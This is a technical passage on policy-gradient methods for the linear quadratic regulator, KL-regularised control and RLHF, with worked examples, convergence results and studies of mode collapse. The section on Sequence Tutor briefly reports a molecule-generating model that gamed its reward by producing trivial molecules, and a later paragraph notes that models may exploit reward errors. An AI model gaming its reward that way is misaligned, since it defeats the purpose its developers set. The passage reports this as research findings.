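With $b = 2.25$, the average cost, heating gives $(2 - 2.25) \times 0.5 = -0.125$ and switching off gives $(2.5 - 2.25) \times (-0.5) = -0.125$, so a single trial gives the exact gradient. The two values match only because the actions are equally likely and their costs are fixed, but a baseline close to the average cost usually helps. Recht gives an example of the opposite case, in which rewards lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting a million from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes the plain algorithm about a million times slower.

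The learner can also ignore costs from before an action, since the action can't have influenced them. The expected cost from the action onwards is the Q-function, and the natural baseline is the value of the current state. This gives the usual form of the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(u_t \mid x_t)\,\big(Q^\pi(x_t,u_t) - V^\pi(x_t)\big)\Big]$$

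The difference $Q^\pi - V^\pi$ is called the advantage. Here it measures how much more an action costs than the policy's actions do on average in the same state.

The learner does not start with these functions. Tu and Recht (2018) point out in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that computing a good baseline requires knowledge of the dynamics, which a model-free learner lacks, so it has to estimate the baseline from trajectories too. An actor-critic algorithm uses a critic to make this estimate. After each action, the critic's estimate replaces the costs the learner would otherwise have to collect by running the policy to the end.

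A critic lowers the variance but introduces bias. If its estimates are wrong, the average gradient is wrong too, and more trials with the same critic don't correct the error. The critic also usually learns by bootstrapping, which carries the risk of divergence described above. Vernade and colleagues warn that the standard actor-critic algorithms with neural networks have no convergence guarantees and that developers must still use them cautiously.

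A baseline doesn't remove the variance that comes from exploration. The formula requires a random policy, so a learner with continuous controls has to add noise to them. Recht considers a problem without dynamics, in which the learner minimises the squared length of a vector of $d$ controls. At the optimum the true gradient is zero, but the typical size of an estimate is proportional to $\sigma d^{1.5}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. An estimate is therefore typically 1,000 times as large with 100 controls as with one. Reducing the noise shrinks this error at the optimum, but elsewhere another part of the error grows in proportion to $1/\sigma$.

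### Gradient descent on the gain

The scalar regulator $x' = x + u$ has an exact gradient, so it shows how the method behaves without sampling errors. From $x = 1$, the rule $u = -kx$ has the total cost $P_K$ from the previous section. That cost and its slope are

$$J(k) = \frac{1+k^2}{2k-k^2}, \qquad J'(k) = \frac{2(k^2+k-1)}{(2k-k^2)^2}$$

for gains between 0 and 2. The slope is zero at $k = 0.618$, which is also the gain from the Riccati equation. Gradient descent repeats the update $k \leftarrow k - \alpha J'(k)$ with a step size $\alpha$.

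With $\alpha = 0.1$, gradient descent starts at $k = 1$, where the cost and the slope are both 2. The first step lowers $k$ to 0.8 and the cost to 1.71. The next three steps give gains of 0.705, 0.656 and 0.634, with costs of 1.639, 1.622 and 1.619, against a minimum of 1.618. Policy iteration approaches the minimum faster, reaching a cost of 1.625 after one step.

The same step size fails when we start from $k = 1.9$. This gain still stabilises the system, but each period turns an error of $x$ into $-0.9x$, so the error dies out slowly and the total cost is 24.3. The slope is about 250, so a step of 0.1 times the slope moves the gain by 25, to about −23. With that gain, the error grows 24-fold each period. The true cost is now infinite, although the formula for $J$ gives −0.92.

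The slope pointed in the right direction, but it was accurate only near the current gain. Near the edge of the stable range, the slope grows with the inverse square of the distance to the edge. At $k = 1.9$, any step size above 0.0076 makes the system unstable by taking the gain below zero. At $k = 1.99$, the limit is 0.00008. No fixed step size is safe for every stabilising gain, so the learner must choose a step size based on how close the starting gain is to the edge. If it estimates the slope from samples, it must also leave a margin for error. PPO, the policy gradient algorithm that OpenAI used for fine-tuning, also limits the size of its policy updates.

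### Convergence in the matrix problem

The scalar cost is convex (bowl-shaped) for gains between 0 and 2. With several state variables, the gain is a matrix $K$, and the cost may not be convex. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives a problem with three state variables in which two gains have finite costs but their average has an infinite cost.

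This can happen with only two rooms. Under one gain, the next error in room 1 is four times the current error in room 2, and the next error in room 2 is zero. Under another gain, the rooms swap roles. Either gain removes all errors within two periods. Under the average of the two gains, each room's next error is twice the other room's current error, so errors double every period.

For a non-convex function, gradient descent may stop at a local minimum that is far from the best solution. Fazel and colleagues prove that LQR has no such minima, because its cost is gradient dominated. This means that a constant $\lambda$ exists for which every stabilising gain satisfies

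$$J(K) - J(K^*) \le \lambda\, \|\nabla J(K)\|^2$$

where $K^*$ is the optimal gain. If the gradient is small, the cost must be close to the optimum. Their formula gives $\lambda = 1.17$ for the scalar regulator, so a gain with a slope of 0.1 costs at most 0.012 more than the best one.

This result requires starting states that vary in every direction. If room 2 always started on target and never left it, the part of the gain that responds to room 2 would not affect the cost. The slope of the cost with respect to that part would be zero, even if it would handle a real error badly. Random disturbances during operation can provide the variation instead.

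Gradient dominance would guarantee fast convergence if the slope also changed at a limited rate, but the scalar example shows that this rate has no limit near the edge of stability. Fazel and colleagues solve this by proving that the cost is almost smooth away from the edge and choosing a step size small enough to keep the gain in that region. The permitted step size depends on the cost of the starting gain.

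For known dynamics, they prove that three versions of the method reach the optimum, with a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy:

- **Gradient descent** uses the plain gradient and has the weakest bound.
- **Natural policy gradient** also divides by a matrix that measures how large the states become under the current gain. Its bound is better.
- **The Gauss–Newton method** additionally divides by the curvature of the one-step cost. It has the best bound, and with a suitable step size it is the same as policy iteration.

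In the scalar regulator, the division helps because the divisor grows with the slope near the edge of stability. At $k = 1.9$ the slope of 250 is dangerously steep, but the appropriate divisor is 266, so the gain falls by only 0.94, to 0.96.

When the dynamics are unknown, Fazel and colleagues estimate the gradient by adding a small random matrix to the gain, running the system for a limited time, and multiplying the observed cost by the random matrix. The average over many runs, suitably scaled, approximates the gradient. In the scalar problem at $k = 1$, with random changes of ±0.1, the two possible estimates are −18.3 and 22.3. Their average is 2.02, close to the true slope of 2, but a single run gives a poor estimate, as it does with REINFORCE.

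With enough runs, this method also reaches the optimum with high probability. The number needed is polynomial in the size of the problem and the required accuracy, though Fazel and colleagues didn't try to make it small in their proof. They perturbed the gain rather than the actions because this is easier to analyse, and thought REINFORCE might well have a lower variance.

They left open how to run the Gauss–Newton method from samples. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) gives one way to do this, using noisy data to estimate the matrices needed for the Gauss–Newton and natural gradient updates.

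### Conditions for the guarantee

All of these results assume that the starting gain already stabilises the system. If the system is stable on its own, the starting gain can be zero. For an unstable system, finding a stabilising gain can be a large part of the problem, and if the starting gain has infinite cost, there is no gradient to follow to a better one.

Fazel and colleagues suggest replacing the infinite horizon with a finite one, over which every gain has a finite cost. Discounting can also make the cost finite. In the unstable system $x' = 2x + u$, the error doubles each period without control and its square quadruples, so the discounted cost is finite if $\gamma$ is below 0.25. A learner can start with $\gamma$ below this threshold, improve the gain, and raise $\gamma$ in stages. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) uses policy gradients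 to find a stabilising controller in the harder case where the controller receives measurements instead of the full state.

Gradient dominance is also in doubt when measurements are incomplete, as in the LQG problem, which adds noise to LQR as well. Earlier researchers reported that the property can fail there, and *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (2025) revisits the question.

Real systems are also never exactly linear. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Policy gradient converges to the globally optimal policy for nearly linear-quadratic regulators*, add a small nonlinear term to the dynamics and a matching term to the policy. The cost can then have many local minima, so policy gradient started from an arbitrary gain may get stuck. They show that if the nonlinear term is small enough, the best policy lies close to the solution of an ordinary LQR problem, and the cost is convex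 in a region containing both. Gradient descent from the LQR solution therefore reaches the optimum.

When the dynamics are unknown, Han and colleagues find the starting point for policy gradients by fitting all the coefficients of the dynamics with least squares and solving a Riccati equation. They also assume that the learner knows the form of the nonlinear terms. Because their data are noise-free, the fit recovers the coefficients exactly, so the learner already has a perfect model when the model-free search begins. The theorem therefore supports using policy gradients to refine a controller based on a linear model much more than it supports learning from scratch.

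### How much data the methods need

Recht compared the approaches on the problem of moving an object along a line, where the state is the object's position and velocity and the control is a force. The controller had to bring the object to a target without using much force, and every simulation lasted 10 time steps. Nominal control, which fits a model and then treats it as exact, needed one simulation. The 10 samples from that simulation were enough to estimate the dynamics to three digits, and the resulting controller was almost optimal.

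Policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples, although it had only two numbers to learn. Recht couldn't get it to converge until he added a baseline and a more elaborate step-size rule. But least-squares policy iteration, a model-free relative of Bradtke's algorithm, also found a nearly optimal controller from 10 samples, so the result doesn't count against every model-free method.

In his other test, which was harder for all the methods, three heat sources in an idealised data centre warm up by about 1% per period and pass heat to their neighbours, and cooling is expensive. If a fitted model puts one of the growth rates slightly below 1 instead of slightly above, the controller treats that source as stable and hardly cools it. Because of this, nominal control often failed to stabilise the system. A robust version, which allows for the likely error in the model, did much better.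 The model-free methods remained far behind even with ten times as much data, and least-squares policy iteration now performed worse than random search over gains.

These are two small simulations, and poor tuning can make an algorithm look worse than it is. Tu and Recht prove a result that doesn't depend on tuning. They compare two ways to evaluate a fixed policy, fitting a model and fitting the value function directly. On a family of systems with $n$ state variables, after the same large number of samples, the squared error is proportional to $n^2$ for the model-based method and at least proportional to $n^3$ for the direct method. They also show that no method can improve on $n^2$ for these systems by more than a constant factor.

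They again prove that policy gradient needs more samples than nominal control, this time to find a policy, by several factors of the number of states and controls. Common baselines don't eliminate the difference. The proof covers a narrow case in which control isn't penalized and can cancel the whole state in one period. They chose this case because it ensures that policy gradient converges. Both results apply in the limit of very large samples.

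Later analyses have improved the guarantees for policy gradients. Li and Xie (2026), in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, list the bounds on the number of interactions needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimal cost. Fazel and colleagues gave an unspecified polynomial, and later bounds were roughly $1/\epsilon^5$, $1/\epsilon^2$, $1/\epsilon^{1.5}$ and finally $1/\epsilon$. To make the error ten times smaller, a learner needs 100,000 times as many interactions under the $1/\epsilon^5$ bound and ten times as many under the $1/\epsilon$ bound.

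Li and Xie reach $1/\epsilon$ with an algorithm that updates the gain after only a few interactions. Most earlier proofs required long runs or large batches before each update, so that the estimated gradient was nearly exact. With rough estimates, a single bad step can produce a gain that no longer stabilises the system, and some earlier proofs assumed that this never happens. Li and Xie track a quantity that equals the excess cost as long as all previous costs and gradient estimates have stayed within set limits. They show that this quantity very probably remains small, which implies that the limits very probably hold throughout. The algorithm still needs a stabilising gain at the start.

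Even the best of these bounds compares poorly with fitting a model in the problem that Li and Xie study, because that problem has no noise and a fixed number of varied interactions determines the dynamics exactly, as for Bradtke's beam. Li and Xie defend model-free methods on the grounds that these methods save computation, as Sutton and colleagues did in 1991. They add that a gradient method that needs little computation improves the policy from the beginning, while a model-based learner first has to collect data for some time.

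### When a good model is hard to build

LQR favours model-based methods, since the true dynamics are linear and a few matrices describe them completely. Advocates of direct methods reply that a policy is often much simpler than the system it controls. A robot walking on rough ground needs a rule for moving its legs, while a full model would have to predict every contact between its feet and the ground. A wrong model can also permanently limit performance. Tu and Recht report a common rule of thumb among practitioners that model-free methods need more data but end up with better policies, because model errors don't limit them.

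Hu and colleagues add cases where the standard alternatives don't apply. If a controller must act on camera images, the state is no longer a short list of numbers, but a neural network can still learn to map pixels to actions by gradient descent. If several controllers each see only part of the system, the problem often can't be made convex in the usual way, so direct optimisation becomes the main option. Hu and colleagues also note that direct methods have been popular with control practitioners where the model is poorly understood, but unpopular with theorists because the guarantees were weak.

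The evidence from robotics is mixed. Recht and two colleagues trained simulated walking robots by random search over linear policies and matched the best results of the time. Recht took this as a sign that the benchmark tasks were easier than researchers had believed. Training the simulated humanoid was slow in almost a quarter of the runs, even with good settings. More recently, Vernade and colleagues trained a running robot with an actor-critic algorithm, which needed about 200,000 samples to learn the gait. They report that in complex environments, reusing stored experience can match or beat planning with a learned model.

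Many applications of reinforcement learning rely on a simulator, which can easily supply 200,000 samples. A physical machine wears out, and it can break whenever an update produces an unstable policy. The standard policy gradient objective does not account for what happens during training. Vernade and colleagues note that engineers must therefore write safety requirements into the cost function, and that the learner may still violate them before it finishes learning.

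## KL control: maximising reward while staying close to a reference model

The regulator in the last two sections penalises the square of the control signal. RLHF instead penalises the KL divergence between the language model and its reference model. Control theorists have studied this kind of penalty since the 2000s under the name KL control. In their problems, a system has passive dynamics, which describe how it moves when nobody controls it, and the controller is penalised for changing the probabilities of what happens next.

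### Linearly solvable control

In 2005 the physicist Bert Kappen showed that a logarithmic change of variable makes the Bellman equation linear for a class of noisy systems in continuous time. Emanuel Todorov presented a version for discrete steps in 2006 and extended it in 2009. In Todorov's version, the controller directly chooses the probability $\pi(x' \mid x)$ of each next state. Every period adds a cost $c(x)$ for the current state and a charge for the divergence from the passive dynamics $p(x' \mid x)$:

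$$J^*(x) = c(x) + \min_\pi \big\{ D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[J^*(x')] \big\}$$

The minimum is what makes Bellman equations hard to solve. To remove it, let $z(x) = e^{-J^*(x)}$, so that a state with a low cost-to-go has a high $z$. The expression in braces becomes

$$\sum_{x'} \pi(x' \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(x' \mid x)}{p(x' \mid x)\, z(x')}$$

This would be a KL divergence if the products $p(x' \mid x)\, z(x')$ added up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $G(x)$, turns the expression into a true KL divergence minus $\ln G(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions match. The best choice is therefore

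$$\pi^*(x' \mid x) = \frac{p(x' \mid x)\, z(x')}{G(x)}$$

and the minimum is $-\ln G(x)$. Putting this into the Bellman equation and taking exponentials gives

$$z(x) = e^{-c(x)} \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\, z(x')$$

Each unknown $z$ is now multiplied only by known numbers, so the equations are linear and can be solved without searching over actions. The sum is an average over the passive dynamics, so a learner can estimate $z$ by watching the system run without control. Todorov also used the linearity to build controllers for new final goals by mixing existing ones.

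The scalar regulator from the earlier sections, $x' = x + u$ with cost $x^2 + u^2$, fits this scheme if we add normally distributed noise with variance 0.5. Shifting the mean of the next state by $u$ then produces a KL divergence of exactly $u^2$ from the uncontrolled distribution. The quadratic part of the cost-to-go satisfies the same Riccati equation as before, $P = 1 + P/(1+P)$, and the average control is again $u = -0.618x$. The only difference is that a controller free to choose the whole distribution also reduces the noise variance, from 0.5 to 0.19.

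Few machines let a controller choose the next-state probabilities freely. A heater, for example, can warm a room, but it can't make the weather less variable. Text generation does allow this exactly, because each token leads to one particular next text, so choosing the token probabilities is the same as choosing the next-state probabilities. The passive dynamics here are how the reference model would write without further training.

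### The optimal policy for a language model

Let $y$ be a complete answer to a given prompt and $r(y)$ its reward. The same steps, with rewards in place of costs and $\beta$ as the price of divergence, give the policy that maximises the RLHF objective:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To check this, one can solve the formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective:

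$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$. Any other policy falls below the maximum by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ |
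|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

At $\beta = 1$ the weights are $0.7$, $0.2e = 0.54$ and $0.1e^2 = 0.74$, and dividing by their sum of 1.98 gives the probabilities. The expected reward rises from 0.4 to 1.02, with a divergence of 0.34 nats. At $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 1.62, with a divergence of 1.21 nats. A model that always gave answer C would get a reward of 2, but its divergence would be $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. At $\beta = 1$ its net score would be −0.30, which is worse than the reference model's 0.4.

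Adding the same number to all three rewards would not change the resulting probabilities, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. This is convenient for RLHF, since comparisons between answers can only show how much better one answer is than another.

The optimum also has a token-by-token form, which Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derive by working backwards from the last step:

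$$V^*(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

The value function now includes future KL penalties as well as rewards. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $V^*$ approaches the largest Q-value, as in the ordinary Bellman equation. As $\beta$ grows, $V^*$ approaches the average Q-value under the reference model.

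Suppose answer A is "No", and B and C both start with "Yes" and differ in the next token. The reference model starts with "Yes" with probability 0.3 and then continues with B two thirds of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the exponentiated value after "Yes" is the average $\frac{2}{3}e + \frac{1}{3}e^2 = 4.28$, and after "No" it is 1. The optimal probability of "Yes" is therefore $0.3 \times 4.28 / 1.98 = 0.65$. After "Yes", the optimal policy picks C with probability $\frac{1}{3}e^2 / 4.28 = 0.58$. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.37 for C, as in the table.

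Each step of this calculation is an average, as given by the linear Bellman equation. The equation stops being linear when a tool or a user determines part of the next state, because $Q^*$ then contains an average of $V^*$ over possible replies, and the exponential of an average differs from the average of exponentials.

The linear equation still doesn't give developers a finished model, because its sum covers too many texts to compute. They could estimate $Z$ from the reference model's samples, but rare answers with high rewards dominate the sum. At $\beta = 0.5$, answer C makes up 71% of $Z$ although the reference model produces it only 10% of the time. In a real model, the best answers may be so rare that no sample of practical size contains one. Developers therefore train a network to approximate $\pi^*$. Some use DPO, a method that starts from the closed-form solution and needs no separate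 reward model.

### Sequence Tutor

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought KL control to neural networks that generate sequences, mainly to compose melodies. They trained a recurrent network, an older type of sequence model, on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes were in passages that repeated the same note too many times.

Jaques and colleagues wrote a reward function from rules in a composition textbook, such as staying in key, resolving large leaps and repeating short motifs. They knew that the rules were an incomplete definition of a good melody. So they kept a frozen copy of the network as the reference model and penalised divergence from it, to preserve what the network had learned from real songs. The state was the sequence of notes so far and the action was the next note. They compared three learning algorithms:

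- **Q-learning with a modified reward** adds the reference model's log-probability of each note to the reward. This objective has no term that rewards randomness, so its optimal policy is deterministic. Jaques and colleagues made it random afterwards by sampling notes according to their Q-values.
- **Ψ-learning** uses the full KL penalty. Its network learns one number for each note that combines the reference log-probability with the expected future score.
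- **G-learning** solves the same KL problem, but its network learns only the part that comes from the rewards. The program then multiplies by the reference probabilities when it picks a note.

They measured the results on 100,000 melodies from each model:

| Measure | Original network | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
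| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

The size of the reward affected the results. Each excessive repetition lost 100 points, and excessive repetition disappeared. A unique highest or lowest note earned only 3 points at the end of a melody, and unique highest notes became less common. A fourth model, trained on the rules alone, drifted so far that the reference model assigned its notes about the same probability as random choices among the 38 available actions. The three models whose training kept a link to the reference model stayed closer to it.

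In a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred all three models' melodies to the original network's. They preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning, with no significant difference between the first two. The test therefore supports combining rules with a reference model, but it doesn't show that the full KL penalty improves on the simpler modified reward. It left out the model trained on rules alone, so it can't show how much the reference model contributed to listeners' enjoyment.

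The second task was to generate molecules as strings of characters. Ψ-learning raised the share of valid molecules from 30% to 36% and improved the score for ease of synthesis, but an overall score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. During development, the model had learned to earn high rewards by generating a single nitrogen atom or an endless chain of carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues added penalties for both, but the final model still tended to generate simple molecules with a lot of carbon. Staying close to the reference model didn't prevent this, because carbon is also common in the reference model's training data. A later section covers some reward errors for which the KL penalty fails altogether.

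According to Zhao and colleagues, nearly all RLHF for language models now uses the same penalty.

### Reward maximisation or Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the KL penalty changes the kind of problem being solved. Without the penalty, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. They call this "distribution collapse" and cite signs of it in translation, summarisation, dialogue and programming. They distinguish it from poor exploration and a wrong reward, because even if both were perfect, a story generator trained only to maximise reward would end up telling a single story.

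With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the three-answer example, subtract 2 from every reward, which doesn't change the optimum. The rewards are then −2, −1 and 0, and their exponentials are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If these are the probabilities that a reader finds each answer acceptable, then

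$$P(\text{C} \mid \text{acceptable}) = \frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.7 \times 0.14 + 0.2 \times 0.37 + 0.1 \times 1} = 0.37$$

which is the optimum at $\beta = 1$. The column for $\beta = 0.5$ is what one gets after two independent readers have both found the answer acceptable. In this reading, lowering $\beta$ means counting the same evidence more heavily.

The identity in the previous part of this section shows that RLHF minimises the divergence from this posterior, a procedure statisticians call variational inference. Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of this view is that developers can first decide which distribution of answers they want, and then choose how to produce it. If a model should never swear, for example, they can define the target as the reference model with all swearing removed and every other answer in its old proportions. They can then approximate the target by training,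 or use rejection sampling, which draws answers from the reference model and discards some. In the example, keeping each answer with its probability of being acceptable yields the exact optimum at $\beta = 1$, but discards 73% of the draws.

They also argue from empirical evidence that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. Reinforcement learning without the penalty leads to collapse, while some methods that minimise a different divergence, and aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning, work about as well as RLHF. But the reward still defines the target distribution, so this conclusion concerns only the form of the objective. They concede that their account doesn't explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments, and that it gives little help with choosing settings such as $\beta$.

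In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) applies the idea of conditioning on preferences to the initial training on internet text. He found that using feedback from the start tends to work better than adding it only in fine-tuning. Developers nevertheless still use RLHF widely.

Control theorists had connected the control and inference readings before RLHF existed. Kappen, Gómez and Opper treated optimal control as an inference problem in a 2012 paper, and the equations are the same under both readings. One technical objection to the control reading is that the KL penalty makes the reward depend on the policy, which a standard Markov decision process doesn't allow. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) answers this objection by treating text generation as a regularised Markov decision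 process, in which the penalty is a separate term in the objective.

The control view also includes a state, which is the unfinished answer. Korbak and colleagues treat a whole answer as one object and write that language models have no notion of state, so their target does not give the values of unfinished answers, and a critic needs those values.

The state matters even more when the model interacts with something random. Suppose a model can either answer directly, for a reward of 1, or call a tool that leads to a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability. The reference model picks each option half the time. Both options have an expected reward of 1, so the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ still picks each half the time. Conditioning on a good outcome gives a different answer. The weight of the direct answer is $0.5e = 1.36$ and that of the tool is $0.5 \times (0.5e^2 + 0.5) = 2.10$, so the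 posterior probability of calling the tool is 61%. This is higher than 50% because conditioning also raises the probability that the tool works, which no policy can do. Holding the tool's behaviour fixed and varying only the policy corrects this, but it brings back the control problem. The difference doesn't affect the setting that Korbak and colleagues studied, where the model writes the whole text itself.

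### Loss of diversity

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a penalty on divergence from the reference model prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a model on one type of answer. Its reasoning is that the optimal policy gives every answer a positive probability as long as the reference model does. If the penalty does prevent collapse, RLHF models should remain diverse.

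But a positive probability can be negligibly small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective itself asks for answers with little variety, whichever algorithm optimises it. They start from the same optimum as Korbak and colleagues and compare two answers, so that $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

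GX-Chen and colleagues find two causes of collapse in this formula. One is that the ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At $\beta = 0.001$, a coefficient they use as an example, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival's by about 22,000. A reward model's scores are not nearly accurate enough to justify such a preference.

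The other cause applies when the rewards are equal, as they often are in mathematics, where a checker scores every correct solution 1. The exponential is then 1, and the two solutions keep the ratio they had under the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces a wrong solution 90% of the time, a standard correct one 9% of the time and an unusual correct one 1% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the wrong solution almost disappears, and the correct ones end up at 90% and 10%. Reducing $\beta$ further doesn't change the ratio between the correct solutions.

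Under this formula, training can either increase or reduce diversity. In the three-answer example, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ is more even than the reference model, because the best answers were rare in the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, answer C has a probability of 99.99%. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. This also resolves the apparent conflict with Korbak and colleagues, since the KL penalty can preserve diversity, but only if $\beta$ is large enough for the rewards in use.

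Replacing the reverse KL penalty used in RLHF, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, with forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, leads to a different optimum, but that optimum can also concentrate on a single type of answer. The switch is a common suggestion because many researchers associate reverse KL with concentrating on one type of answer and forward KL with covering all types. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from fitting one distribution to another and doesn't carry over to a penalty added to a reward.

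Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. Two answers have the same probability under the optimal policy if $r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same for both. MARA takes as an anchor a good answer with high probability under the reference model, and raises the rewards of other good answers until their sums match the anchor's. In the mathematics example, the unusual solution needs a reward of $1 + 0.1 \ln 9 = 1.22$, which gives each correct solution a probability of about 50%. Where no good answer exists, the rewards stay unchanged and the policy remains close to the reference model.

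GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using verifiable and non-verifiable tasks, and on a model that designs molecules. It increased diversity without reducing quality, and it worked with either forward or reverse KL, though both penalties failed on their own. MARA still needs a way to determine which answers are good. A checker does this reliably in mathematics, but a reward model might give a bad answer a high score, and MARA would then make that answer as likely as the good ones.

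*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, and describes the KL term as only opposing it. The way policy gradients work gives this some support. When the policy is a simple table of probabilities, each update moves an answer's score in proportion to how likely the answer already is. In the mathematics example, the standard solution's score therefore rises nine times as fast as the unusual one's at first, even though both earn the same reward and any split between them gives the same expected reward. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads the policy to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the three answers would have probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. A KL penalty can still pull the policy towards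 the reference model, but preventing collapse no longer depends on it. The two diagnoses are compatible, since one describes the policy that training leads to and the other describes how the updates get there.

Loss of diversity is also a practical problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that training on verifiable rewards often improves a model's accuracy with one attempt but reduces the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. With ten independent attempts, it solves about 97% of the problems at least once. If training makes it always solve half of the problems in the same way and never solve the rest, its accuracy with one attempt rises to 50%, but its success rate with ten attempts falls to 50%. Li and colleagues propose other measures of divergence as a remedy. The findings on forward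 KL suggest that developers would need to work out the optimum for each new measure before expecting it to help.

*SAGE* (2026) notes that the reverse KL penalty stabilises training and that without it, models may exploit errors in the reward. It keeps the penalty but changes the reference distribution with a second function that gives chosen answers more weight. This improved results on several reasoning benchmarks for both single and repeated attempts.

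Lambert defends reverse KL for a different reason, that it can preserve old knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning, which corresponds to forward KL, trains the model to imitate given answers, and spreading probability over all of them can draw probability away from skills the model already has. Reinforcement learning only needs to move the answers it samples towards higher reward, and can leave other skills unchanged. So a model could retain more of its general knowledge and still give less varied answers to each question. But Li and colleagues report that training on verifiable rewards often causes forgetting too, so the advantage isn't reliable.

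### What the KL term gains statistically

The penalty also makes learning easier, as measured by regret, the total amount by which a learner's policies fall short of the best policy over $T$ rounds of trial and error. Earlier analyses gave bounds proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, the usual rate without a penalty, but Zhao and colleagues prove a bound proportional to $\ln T$. As $T$ increases from 10,000 to 1,000,000, $\sqrt{T}$ grows from 100 to 1,000, while $\ln T$ grows from 9.2 to 13.8.

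The reason is that small errors in the estimated reward do less harm with the penalty. For example, consider two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, where the first is better by 0.1 but the learner estimates that it is worse by 0.1. Without a penalty, the learner always gives the second answer and loses 0.1 per round. With $\beta = 1$, it gives the first answer 47.5% of the time instead of the optimal 52.5%, and its penalised reward is only 0.005 below the optimum. Reducing both differences to 0.05 would halve the loss without a penalty, but would cut the shortfall with the penalty to a quarter. Estimation errors typically shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, so their sum over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Their squares shrink like $1/t$, so the sum of the squares grows only like $\ln T$.

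Earlier proofs dropped the KL term partway through and so obtained the ordinary rate. One previous analysis used the term, but assumed that the learner's data already covered the possible answers well. Zhao and colleagues replace this assumption with an algorithm that explores. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of answers on which it has little information, then applies the closed-form optimum to the sum. Their proof still assumes that the true reward function belongs to a known class of limited complexity. For problems with many steps, it makes two comparable assumptions about Q-functions, and the bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

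Zhao and colleagues connect their theorem to the small amounts of data that RLHF needs. They cite models with 52 billion and 671 billion parameters that improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. The theorem is at most part of the explanation, because those models started from extensive pretraining and standard RLHF adds no exploration bonus.

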